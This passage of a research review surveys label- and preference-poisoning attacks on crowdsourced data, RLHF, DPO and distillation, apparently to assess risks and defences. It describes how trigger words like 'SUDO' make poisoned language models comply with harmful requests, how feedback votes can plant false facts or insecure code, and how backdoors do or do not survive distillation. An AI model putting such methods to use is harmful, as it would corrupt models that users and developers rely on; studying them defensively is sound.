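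Some theoretical results assume independent errors only for the honest annotators and place no limits on how the others behave. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) proved that a developer can still estimate annotators' error rates when almost half of them behave arbitrarily and collude perfectly. Ma and Olshevsky point out that this guarantee requires most annotators to answer most tasks, which is hardly feasible with 50,000 images. Their method works when each annotator sees only a few random tasks. It compares annotators who have tasks in common and discards the most extreme comparisons at each step. Its guarantee holds only if enough annotators share tasks and no annotator is compared with too many adversaries.

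*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) allows the reliable workers to be a minority and the rest to collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The developer wants to use the workers' ratings to find the best items. Since reliable workers roughly agree with one another, they form one large cluster. If they make up at least a fraction α of the workforce, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters that large. The developer rates a few random items and picks the cluster that agrees best with those ratings.

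The developer needs their own ratings when reliable workers are in the minority. An attacker could create a group that behaves exactly like the reliable workers, but with the items shuffled. The two groups would be equally consistent, and the answers alone would not show which to believe. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also needs additional information to tell the honest group from the adversaries. With it, the method can in principle tolerate M − K² adversaries among M annotators for K classes, or 900 out of 1,000 with ten classes. It assumes that the adversaries cannot see the honest annotators' answers.

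These guarantees concern average quality, so they must be extremely tight to rule out a backdoor attack that needs few false labels. FLIP, for example, nearly always succeeds with 2% false labels. Steinhardt and colleagues guarantee that the chosen items are, on average, at most ε worse than the best possible choice. The number of ratings per worker that ensures this grows as 1/(βα³ε⁴), where β is the fraction of items the developer wants to keep. If ε has to be 0.02, 1/ε⁴ alone is 6.25 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this growth rate is probably not the best achievable, so it does not show that ruling out such attacks is impossible.

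### Accounts, caps, random assignment and gold questions

Redundancy helps only if the votes come from different people. Mechanical Turk does not let an account repeat a task, but an attacker with several accounts can still outvote two honest annotators, which is known as a Sybil attack. Karger and colleagues say a platform cannot stop a worker from starting again with a new account. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that groups accounts by the similarity of their answers and uses gold questions to find the fraudulent groups. The defence worked well in experiments, but an attacker who recognises the gold questions may escape it.

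A cap on tasks per account makes it more work for an attacker to control a large share of the labels. Suppose a developer wants three labels for each of 50,000 images and allows 500 labels per account. The job then needs 300 accounts, and an attacker needs 30 of them to supply 10% of the labels. Without a cap, a single account might supply that many. The main drawback for the developer is delay, because it has to recruit more workers, and some batches on open platforms already take very long to finish.

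Caps also make it harder to judge reliability. In the analysis by Karger and colleagues, weighting improves on majority vote only if

(labels per task − 1) · (tasks per worker − 1) · q² > 1

For 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours, q was estimated at about 0.175. With three labels per task, each worker would have to do at least 18 tasks before weighting could help. In the experiment, the weighted method began to do better at around eight labels per task, while the formula had predicted about five.

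Random assignment prevents an attacker from picking out all the images of trucks or sending several accounts to the same image. Workers on Mechanical Turk typically choose their own tasks, so the developer has to mix the images into random batches before uploading them. This takes little effort, but annotators can no longer specialise in the subjects they know best.

Gold questions test annotators directly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels should get 20. Someone has to establish the right answers, and workers start to notice repeats if the pool of gold questions is too small.

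Gold questions are good at catching annotators who are careless or lie a lot, but a good score is weak evidence of honesty. If an annotator's lies fall on gold questions as often as on other tasks, someone who lies on 20% of tasks has about a 1% chance of passing all 20 gold questions, while someone who lies on 3% has a 54% chance. Even a single wrong answer would hardly be suspicious, since honest people make mistakes too. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that workers who collude may also defeat gold questions.

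Strict vetting can also be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a language task in which the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers. Because they still paid everyone, the price of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who called themselves English-language experts. If a job is small enough, hiring people the developer knows may therefore be cheaper as well as safer than using an anonymous crowd.

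### A worked example

Suppose a developer assigns 50,000 images to annotators at random, and a group of attackers supplies 10% of the labels. Assume honest annotators never err and the attackers always agree on a false class. The figures below are arithmetic from these assumptions, not published results.

With one label per image, the attackers decide the labels of 10% of the images, or 5,000. With three, they need at least two of the votes:

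3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 1,400 images

With five, they need at least three:

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 430 images

Five labels per image cost the developer five times as much as one, and they cut the attackers' reach by more than 90%.

The benefit depends on the attackers being a small minority:

| Labels per image | Images controlled with 10% of the labelling | Share of the labelling needed to control 20% of images | Share needed to control 60% |
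|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 20% | 60% |
| Three | 1,400 | 29% | 57% |
| Five | About 430 | 33% | 55% |

Once attackers supply more than half of the labels, majority voting works in their favour.

Both assumptions affect the result. If honest annotators sometimes choose the attackers' false class by mistake, a single attacker can win a vote of three. About 12,150 images would have exactly one attacker among their three annotators. If each honest annotator had a 2% chance of making that mistake, the attackers would win on roughly 480 more images. But attackers who cannot compare their assignments may not know where they have a majority, and they would waste many false labels on images where they are outvoted.

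### FLIP with part of the dataset

Random assignment also prevents attackers from choosing which images they label. If FLIP selects 1,000 images from the full dataset, attackers with 10% of the labelling would control only about 100 of them with one label per image, 28 with three and 9 with five. They would do better to design the attack around the images they can reach.

Jha and colleagues tested a similar case, giving the attacker a random part of CIFAR-10 and training the victim model on the whole dataset. The table shows attack success with the sinusoidal trigger.

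| Share of the images available to the attacker | 300 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 28.7% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 45.8% | 68.4% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |

With 20% of the images, FLIP did no better than relabelling random trucks from the full dataset, which achieved 16.2% at 1,000 flips. With 60%, it was a serious attack. In the worked example, the attackers control at most 10% of the images, and with five labels per image they control fewer than 1,000 in total. On these numbers, an attacker who does a tenth of the labelling would probably fail to plant this backdoor.

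That comparison is only a rough guide. Jha and colleagues tested no share smaller than 20%, so anything below that is extrapolation, and they used one dataset and one trigger. Their attacker also had its whole share of the images before choosing any labels, whereas a platform may hand out tasks a few at a time. A real attacker could be better off in other ways. If the images are public, it can study all of them even though it labels only some. Other attacks may also need fewer labels. GCB reportedly succeeds on CIFAR-10 with about 45 false labels, although its attacker can choose the most suitable images from nearly the whole dataset.

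### When honest annotators use the same model

Annotators can make the same mistakes without conspiring, for example by asking the same language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Of those 44, 31.8% had seen suspiciously similar answers from different workers, and 13.6% had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment.

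The 44% is a share of researchers, not annotators, and it depends on what the researchers noticed. Those with more than five years' experience reported model use more often, at 60%, which suggests that others may have missed it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two older figures for the workers themselves. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

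All of these figures concern written answers, so they do not measure how many annotators ask a model to choose a class or a score. Annotators may be less tempted to use a model when the task takes one click, but that use is also harder to detect because a class name has no writing style.

Majority voting corrects fewer errors when annotators copy from the same model. If three annotators each answer a two-class question with 90% accuracy and err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each also has a one-in-three chance of copying the answer from the same model, which is 90% accurate too, each annotator is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is wrong 4.7% of the time. If all three always copy from the model, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single annotator. Dawid-Skene can make this worse, because annotators who copy from the same source agree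 with one another and may therefore look reliable.

When annotators copy answers from a model, whoever controls the model also controls those answers. If a third of all answers come from one model, they decide the majority vote of three annotators on about 26% of the images, assuming the other annotators never err. To decide as many through paid accounts, an attacker would need to do almost a third of the labelling. It is pessimistic to assume that everyone who copies uses the same model, but models from different companies can also share errors.

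A developer in this position is partly distilling a teacher model without knowing it. The dataset's description still lists human annotators. Unless someone recorded how each annotator worked, the developer doesn't know which labels came from a model or which model produced them.

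## What changes when the label is a choice between two answers?

An annotator who picks the better of two answers to a prompt can give only one false label, which is to pick the worse answer. But the developer uses these preference labels to teach a language model what makes an answer good in general, so false labels can affect the model's answers to prompts that no annotator saw.

### From preferences to a trained model

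The classic procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a language model on example conversations. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, annotators choose between them, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores determines how likely an annotator is to prefer one answer:

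P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The loss is again cross-entropy, with the annotator's choice as a hard label. If the reward model scores A two points above B, it assigns an 88% probability to people choosing A. The loss is then 0.13 if the label is A and 2.13 if it is B. Flipping a label changes the loss by exactly the gap between the two scores, which is 2 here.

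In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because otherwise it tends to produce nonsense that scores well. Annotators do not judge these new answers, so a dishonest annotator can influence them only through the reward model.

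Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and calculates a score from the language model's own probabilities:

score(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability before preference training, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss is the same as before, with these scores in place of the reward model's. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the other answer half as likely. The scores are 0.30 and −0.07, which gives a loss of 0.53. If an attacker flips the label, the loss is 0.89, and the resulting update changes the language model's weights directly.

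### When a false label looks like taste

Honest annotators nearly always agree on whether an image shows a truck, but they often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) noted relatively low agreement among the annotators of preference data published by the AI company Anthropic. A reward model they trained on the unaltered labels matched the human choice in only 73% of test pairs, which they considered a very strong result for such a difficult task.

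Collecting several labels for each item is less useful when honest annotators often disagree. Suppose each honest annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time. A majority vote among three of them selects the worse answer 21.6% of the time. If an attacker who always votes for the worse answer replaces one of the three, that rises to 51%. With five annotators, one attacker raises it from 16.3% to 34.8%. When three people label photographs and one is an attacker, the attacker's wrong label wins only about 4% of the time if each honest annotator has a 2% chance of choosing that same label.

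Dishonest annotators are also harder to detect with these labels. An annotator who often disagrees with the others may be careless or hostile, or may prefer shorter answers. Gold questions need a right answer, which many pairs do not have. An attacker can make detection even harder by flipping labels only on pairs where the two answers are about equally good, as several of the attacks below do.

Developers may not pay for several annotators to label the same pair of answers. In the Anthropic data, a single annotator wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers.

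### The jailbreak backdoor

Rando and Tramèr assume that the attacker is one of these annotators. The attacker writes a prompt asking for something harmful, adds a secret word such as "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, adding the word to any harmful request makes the finished model comply. This attacker controls the prompt as well as the label, which is more than the label-only threat model allows.

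They simulated the attack by adding the trigger to some of the prompts in the published data and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of openly available language models. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer answer above the more harmful one.

| Poisoned share of the preferences | Test prompts without the trigger | Test prompts with the trigger |
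|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 examples) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with 212 poisoned examples the reward model already favoured the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy did not fall. The larger reward model behaved similarly.

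Corrupting the final language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. In both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 examples, and it was stronger at 10%. Poisoning 3% was enough if reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic, such as murder. The topic-specific backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

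The difference probably arises because the attacker does not directly control the last stage, in which the language model generates answers and the corrupted reward model scores them. The reward model can reward harmful behaviour only when the language model happens to produce it, and more poisoned prompts create more opportunities for this. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators.

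The paper concludes that a 5% poisoning rate might be impractical for a real attacker. Its experiments also favored the attacker in other ways, since the developer reused the same prompts in both stages and did not check the labels. The paper points out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so an annotator who only ranks could not insert the word "SUDO".

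### Flipping preferences and inserting new ones

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an attacker who can only flip preferences. Their method, RankPoison, aims to make a model give longer answers, which cost more to produce and more to buy for customers who pay by the token. The attacker first finds pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, then keeps those whose answers have similar reward scores, so that the flips do little damage to the model's safety. Finally, the attacker flips the preferences in the pairs with the largest difference in length.

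After an attacker used RankPoison to flip 5% of the preferences, a 7-billion-parameter model gave a longer answer than the unpoisoned model on 73.1% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When the attacker instead flipped random pairs in which the shorter answer had won, 57.1% of answers were longer. RankPoison also increased the share of answers rated harmful by less than random flips did, from 7.4% for the unpoisoned model to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random flips.

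RankPoison can also plant a backdoor without altering any prompts, because the trigger that Wang and colleagues chose, the word "How", already occurs in the data, as the cloudy sky does in photographs. The attacked model gave longer answers than the unpoisoned one to 70.2% of the questions with the trigger, but also to 54.4% of the others, so the separation is far from clean. The share of harmful answers to questions without the trigger also rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a developer might notice in an ordinary safety test.

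The attacker in these experiments could see the entire preference dataset, which an annotator normally cannot. But the attack still worked when Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model in the selection step with a publicly available model for detecting harmful content. They also tried a simple defence. Removing the 5% of training examples with the highest loss reduced the share of longer answers only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and the model became less safe. This is not very surprising, since the attack is designed to avoid flips that would produce a large loss.

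An attacker who can add examples has more control over what the model will say. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted new preference pairs in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. They used another language model to write these answers to closely resemble the originals. They poisoned two datasets, adding 3,500 pairs (1%) to one built from Reddit votes and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to a part of the Anthropic data.

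Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of the model's answers that mentioned the name with the intended sentiment rose over three rounds of training and ended at 10% or more. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks that aimed to promote a name, the model included it in at least 95% of its answers, often where it was irrelevant, so a developer would almost certainly notice. Attacks that aimed to spread criticism were less successful.

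The poisoned answers entered the training data of both the language model and the reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used an unpoisoned reward model to rank the poisoned language model's answers, it seldom picked one with the planted name unless most of the answers contained it. They therefore recommend getting the two models' data from different sources. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this check.

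### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the jailbreak attack on models trained with DPO, using the same Anthropic data. When they chose examples at random, they needed to poison 4–5% of the data, about as much as Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured success differently, but removing the reward model did not obviously reduce the share of data a random attack had to poison.

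Careful selection of the pairs to poison was worthwhile with DPO, although choosing examples by the gap in reward had brought little benefit with PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model with DPO and ranked the pairs by the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. They then poisoned the pairs with the largest differences, which have the greatest effect on training when flipped.

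GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, poisoning the top 0.5% gave a rating of 3.42 on Llama 2, compared with 2.26 for a random 0.5% and 3.43 for a random 4%. The advantage was smaller when a separate reward model scored the answers on its own scale: the top 0.5% scored 2.46, a random 4% scored 3.02 and a random 5% scored 4.26.

Two findings make this less alarming for a developer who buys only labels. First, the attack adds a trigger to the prompts. Without the trigger, an attacker had to flip the labels on about 25% of the data when choosing examples carefully, and 50% otherwise. Second, the most effective examples to poison depend on the model. The top 0.5% of examples for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with either. An attacker who chooses examples using a different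 model from the developer's may therefore lose much of the advantage of careful selection.

In the widest comparison of models, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of the pairs to mention a brand or a political subject, and added the question "What do you think?" to the prompts as a trigger. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger increased mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the newer Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 31.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78.3 for the 14-billion and 54.0 for the 32-billion.

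The other test is closer to label flipping. Fu and colleagues added the trigger to 5% of the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers according to one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They prioritized pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, which would make the swaps harder to spot. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell in every model, by 21 to 58 points on the benchmark's scale, but honesty never fell by more than 12 points.

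Changing the training method helped only a little. In a comparison on Llama 2, the average damage was 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, a variant less prone to overfitting. The damage was still 28.6 points with rDPO, a variant designed to tolerate noisy preferences. The noise rDPO was designed for comes from honest mistakes, which, unlike poisoned labels, do not all point in the same direction.

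Research on pure preference flipping continues. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* defines the attacker's problem as follows:

minimise the number of flipped preferences, subject to ‖π − π†‖₁ ≤ ε

Here π is the model DPO produces from the altered data, π† is the model the attacker wants, and ε is the largest difference between the two that the attacker will accept. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also considers an attacker who can flip only a fixed number of labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) examines what happens when a defence relies on a wrong estimate of that number.

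### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Unlike a paid annotator, a user chooses both the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer. The user may therefore seem able to reinforce only things the model already says.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a simple way round this. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two supplied answers, for example that a "wag" is an African jungle animal or that no such species exists. The attacker then votes for the false answer. A coin toss suits the attack because the model must give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not so often that training has nothing left to reinforce. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check this step and trained much smaller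 models.

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them malicious. The training method needs only a vote on each answer. When later given a multiple-choice question about the invented animal, the model chose the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

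The attack was much less effective on open-ended questions. The model did not repeat the invented facts or the false news, even when 40% of 5,000 pieces of feedback were malicious. With 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, it did so in 16% of its answers. The attack worked much better on code. With the original 200 malicious votes, 60% of the model's programs switched off a standard security check on internet connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

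The paper also reports results for DPO and describes the effects as comparable, but the numbers are far smaller. The model chose the false statement in 11% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 5% of open-ended answers. All the experiments were simulations in which malicious votes went straight into training. A company may filter votes, limit how many it accepts from one account, or not train on them at all, and the experiments cannot show how well the attack would work against such measures.

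### Does the share or the number matter?

Suppose an attacker needs 2,100 false preferences to corrupt a model trained on 42,500. If success depends on the number of false preferences, 2,100 is still enough when the dataset grows to a million. If it depends on their share of the dataset, the attacker then needs about 50,000, and a developer can make an attack harder by collecting more honest labels.

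Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this question at the largest scale so far in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more training data for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. They planted a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but it did not work with 100.

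This experiment poisoned whole documents. Each contained ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so the attacker wrote everything the model was supposed to learn. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens of the attacker's text. An attacker who controls 250 preference labels only chooses, 250 times, between two answers that someone else wrote. The result is therefore not evidence that 250 false preferences would be enough.

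Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did. But the attacker again supplied the complete example, with the question, the trigger and the harmful answer.

The evidence on preferences themselves is mixed. Hillel and colleagues varied the amount of honest feedback and found that the number of malicious votes mattered most. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. This is the most direct test, but it used multiple-choice questions and a small model.

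Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, because two passes of reinforcement learning at 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. However, the second pass only repeated the same prompts. Rando and Tramèr also kept the dataset the same size, so a larger poisoned share always meant more distinct poisoned examples.

The same problem affects the relationship Fu and colleagues found between the share of poisoned pairs and the logarithm of the number of mentions. In their fitted curve for Llama 3 8B and the word "Tesla", each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the mentions by about 4.2, so a tenth of a point would increase them by only about 15%. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model dramatically.

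The disagreement may arise partly because honest labels contradict the false ones in some attacks but not in others. If a backdoor depends on a strange word that appears in no honest example, more honest data doesn't contradict it, and the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the dataset. If an attacker flips preferences on ordinary prompts, honest annotators label similar pairs correctly, which trains the model against the flipped labels. That would fit the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed without a trigger. This explanation remains a conjecture for preference labels, since none of these studies held the number of flips fixed while enlarging the honest dataset for both kinds of attack.

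## Does a backdoor in a teacher model reach its student?

The belief that distillation on clean inputs removes backdoors rests on the trigger being absent from the developer's images or prompts. A backdoored teacher misbehaves only when an input contains the trigger, so it should respond to these inputs as a clean model would, and the student should have nothing harmful to copy.

An experiment by Jha and colleagues supports this reasoning. They planted a conventional backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, which then assigned the attacker's class to 99.9% of triggered images. They trained a student on this teacher's predictions for clean images. The trigger worked on the student only 0.2% of the time. The student was also slightly more accurate than its teacher on clean images, at 94.39% against 93.91%.

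Some researchers have used distillation to remove suspected backdoors from models. In neural attention distillation, for example, the student also copies the teacher's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a network responds to. Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks*, say that this method still leaves a noticeable attack success rate and lowers accuracy. Their version also compares the relationships between different kinds of attention map. In tests on six attacks, it reduced attack success by up to 94.85% compared with the older method.

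The argument for distillation depends on the backdoor leaving no trace in the teacher's response to a clean input. The teacher's top answer may show no trace, but a student often learns from all of the teacher's probabilities.

### Traces in the probabilities

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give the standard loss for distilling a classifier:

loss = (1 − w) · cross-entropy(true label, student) + w · τ² · KL(teacher, student)

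The weight w sets how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the true labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Before comparing the two models, the developer divides their raw scores by the temperature τ, which makes the probabilities more even. The factor τ² keeps training steps comparable in size when the temperature changes.

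Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a score of 6 for truck, 3 for car and 1 for deer. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4, they are about 57%, 27% and 16%. Developers raise the temperature so that the student learns more from the smaller probabilities. But if a backdoor has slightly raised the score for "deer" on clean trucks, a higher temperature also makes that increase easier for the student to learn.

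Wang and Zhao suggest why an ordinary backdoor in the teacher does not reach the student. When an attacker trains the teacher on the backdoor and the main task together, at a high learning rate, it may learn the two almost separately. Its outputs on clean images then show almost no sign of the backdoor. To reach the student, an attacker needs a backdoor that slightly changes the teacher's outputs on clean images.

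### False labels with the right top class

Jha and colleagues showed how small these changes can be with softFLIP, their variant of FLIP for distillation, which mixes each soft label that FLIP finds with the correct one:

final label = α · correct label + (1 − α) · FLIP's soft label

Suppose FLIP's soft label for a truck is 90% deer and 10% truck. If α is 0.8, the final label is 82% truck and 18% deer. Whenever α is above one half, the correct class has the largest share, so a developer who compares only the top class with the correct answer will find no errors.

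The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with the same triggers as before.

| Weight on the correct label (α) | ResNet-18, sinusoidal | ResNet-32, sinusoidal | ResNet-32, corner patches | ResNet-32, three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 44.5% |
| 0.6 | 95.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| 0.8 | 86.1% | 99.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 25.3% | 100% | 0.1% |

At α = 0.8, the ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 93.67%, less than half a point below that of a model trained on correct labels. Flipping 1,000 hard labels was slightly less effective and lowered accuracy by more than a point. SoftFLIP has an advantage here because it can alter every label in the dataset. An attacker who controls up to 20% of the weight on each of 50,000 labels controls the equivalent of up to 10,000 whole labels.

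These results also matter for developers who already have correct labels and use the teacher as an extra source. Cross-entropy is linear in the label's shares, so training on the mixed label is the same as training on both labels with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The third row therefore shows what happens, at a temperature of 1, when a developer gives their own correct labels 80% of the weight and a malicious teacher's labels 20%.

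### Could a real teacher produce such labels?

In the softFLIP experiments, Jha and colleagues optimised a label for each image directly, with access to the whole training set, rather than using a teacher model to produce the labels. A company that hosts a teacher could do the same if it knew which public dataset the developer was using, by preparing the labels in advance and returning them on request. Someone who releases a model for download has a harder task, because the network itself has to compute the right soft label from each image. The developer may also crop or flip the images at random before passing them to the teacher, whereas softFLIP gives each image one fixed label.

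Other attacks show that a real network can pass on a backdoor, though by different means. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, designed the first backdoor meant to survive distillation. Their attacker simulates distillation by training the teacher together with a stand-in for the student, and adjusts the trigger until the backdoor survives. The attacker has more freedom than in FLIP, where the trigger is fixed in advance, but has to know what data the developer will use for distillation.

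*Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes a related attack called SCAR, in which the backdoor is dormant in the teacher and becomes active only in the student. A developer who tests the downloaded teacher for backdoors could find nothing wrong, even though distilling it on clean data produces a student that responds to the trigger.

Wang and Zhao question whether these attacks show that a student inherits its teacher's backdoor. An attacker can often find a single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, that makes an unpoisoned classifier misclassify most images. Both attacks optimise their triggers in a way that tends to produce such patterns. If a trigger already fools an unpoisoned model, high attack success in the student does not show that it inherited the backdoor. Wang and Zhao found that even the faintest trigger Ge and colleagues tested was visible and acted as a strong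 universal adversarial perturbation.

The necessary control is the baseline that Dey and Islam measured, with the trigger applied to an honest model. Wang and Zhao call a trigger weak if

P(honest model gives the target class, trigger added) ≤ p₀ + ε

where p₀ is how often the honest model gives the target class without the trigger, and ε is a small margin, such as 0.1. With ten equally common classes, p₀ is about 10%, so a weak trigger may raise the figure to 20% at most.

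The BackWeak paper reports that weak triggers can still reach the student at high success rates. The attacker adds the backdoor by training a clean teacher further in very small steps, so that the backdoor stays entangled with the main task. The attacker does not need to know the student's architecture, the distillation method or the developer's images, but should use images from a source similar to the developer's. This is a more realistic attacker than the one Ge and colleagues assumed. If others can reproduce the result, it will be the best evidence that a downloaded image classifier can poison its student.

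A backdoor can also reach the student through a natural trigger, a feature that varies among ordinary images, like the clouds in the earlier example. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested such triggers in *INK*. The teacher responds to the feature wherever it occurs, so it mislabels some of the developer's clean images and becomes what they call a "poisoned labeler". In their tests, four conventional backdoors mostly failed to reach the student, but the natural triggers worked about as well on the student as on the teacher, or better. A developer who has correct labels for the same images might notice some of the teacher's false labels, but they would look like ordinary mistakes.

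A student can also copy the values a teacher computes internally, which is called feature distillation. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) reports a small test of this method. The researchers uploaded a poisoned classifier to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, downloaded it through a separate account, and distilled it into a student, which inherited the backdoor. The test shows that such an attack was possible, but it doesn't measure how often anyone carries one out, because the researchers attacked only themselves.

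A student can also learn a backdoor from a clean teacher. In Ma (2025), *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, the attacker adds manipulated images to the distillation data without changing the teacher. The teacher labels these images as the target class, and the student learns the backdoor from them. The label-only threat model excludes this attack because the attacker controls inputs, but a developer who downloads both the images and the teacher has to consider it.

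### Six language model backdoors that did not survive

Researchers have only recently run similar tests on language models that write text. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started with six existing backdoors, all designed to make a model answer harmful requests when the trigger appears. Five came from a public benchmark of backdoored models, and the sixth came from the "SUDO" model that Rando and Tramèr released.

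De Muri and colleagues trained a clean copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters from each teacher by logit distillation, using prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They gave each model 300 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the answers. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
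|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All three together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

No student gave harmful answers to more than 5.7% of the requests. But five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The "SUDO" model is more informative because the backdoor's success rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

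De Muri and colleagues attribute these failures to the triggers. Attackers usually choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and these words appeared in only about 1% of the Alpaca instructions. The teacher's responses could therefore give the student few examples linking the trigger to the harmful behaviour.

### Why common words can carry a backdoor

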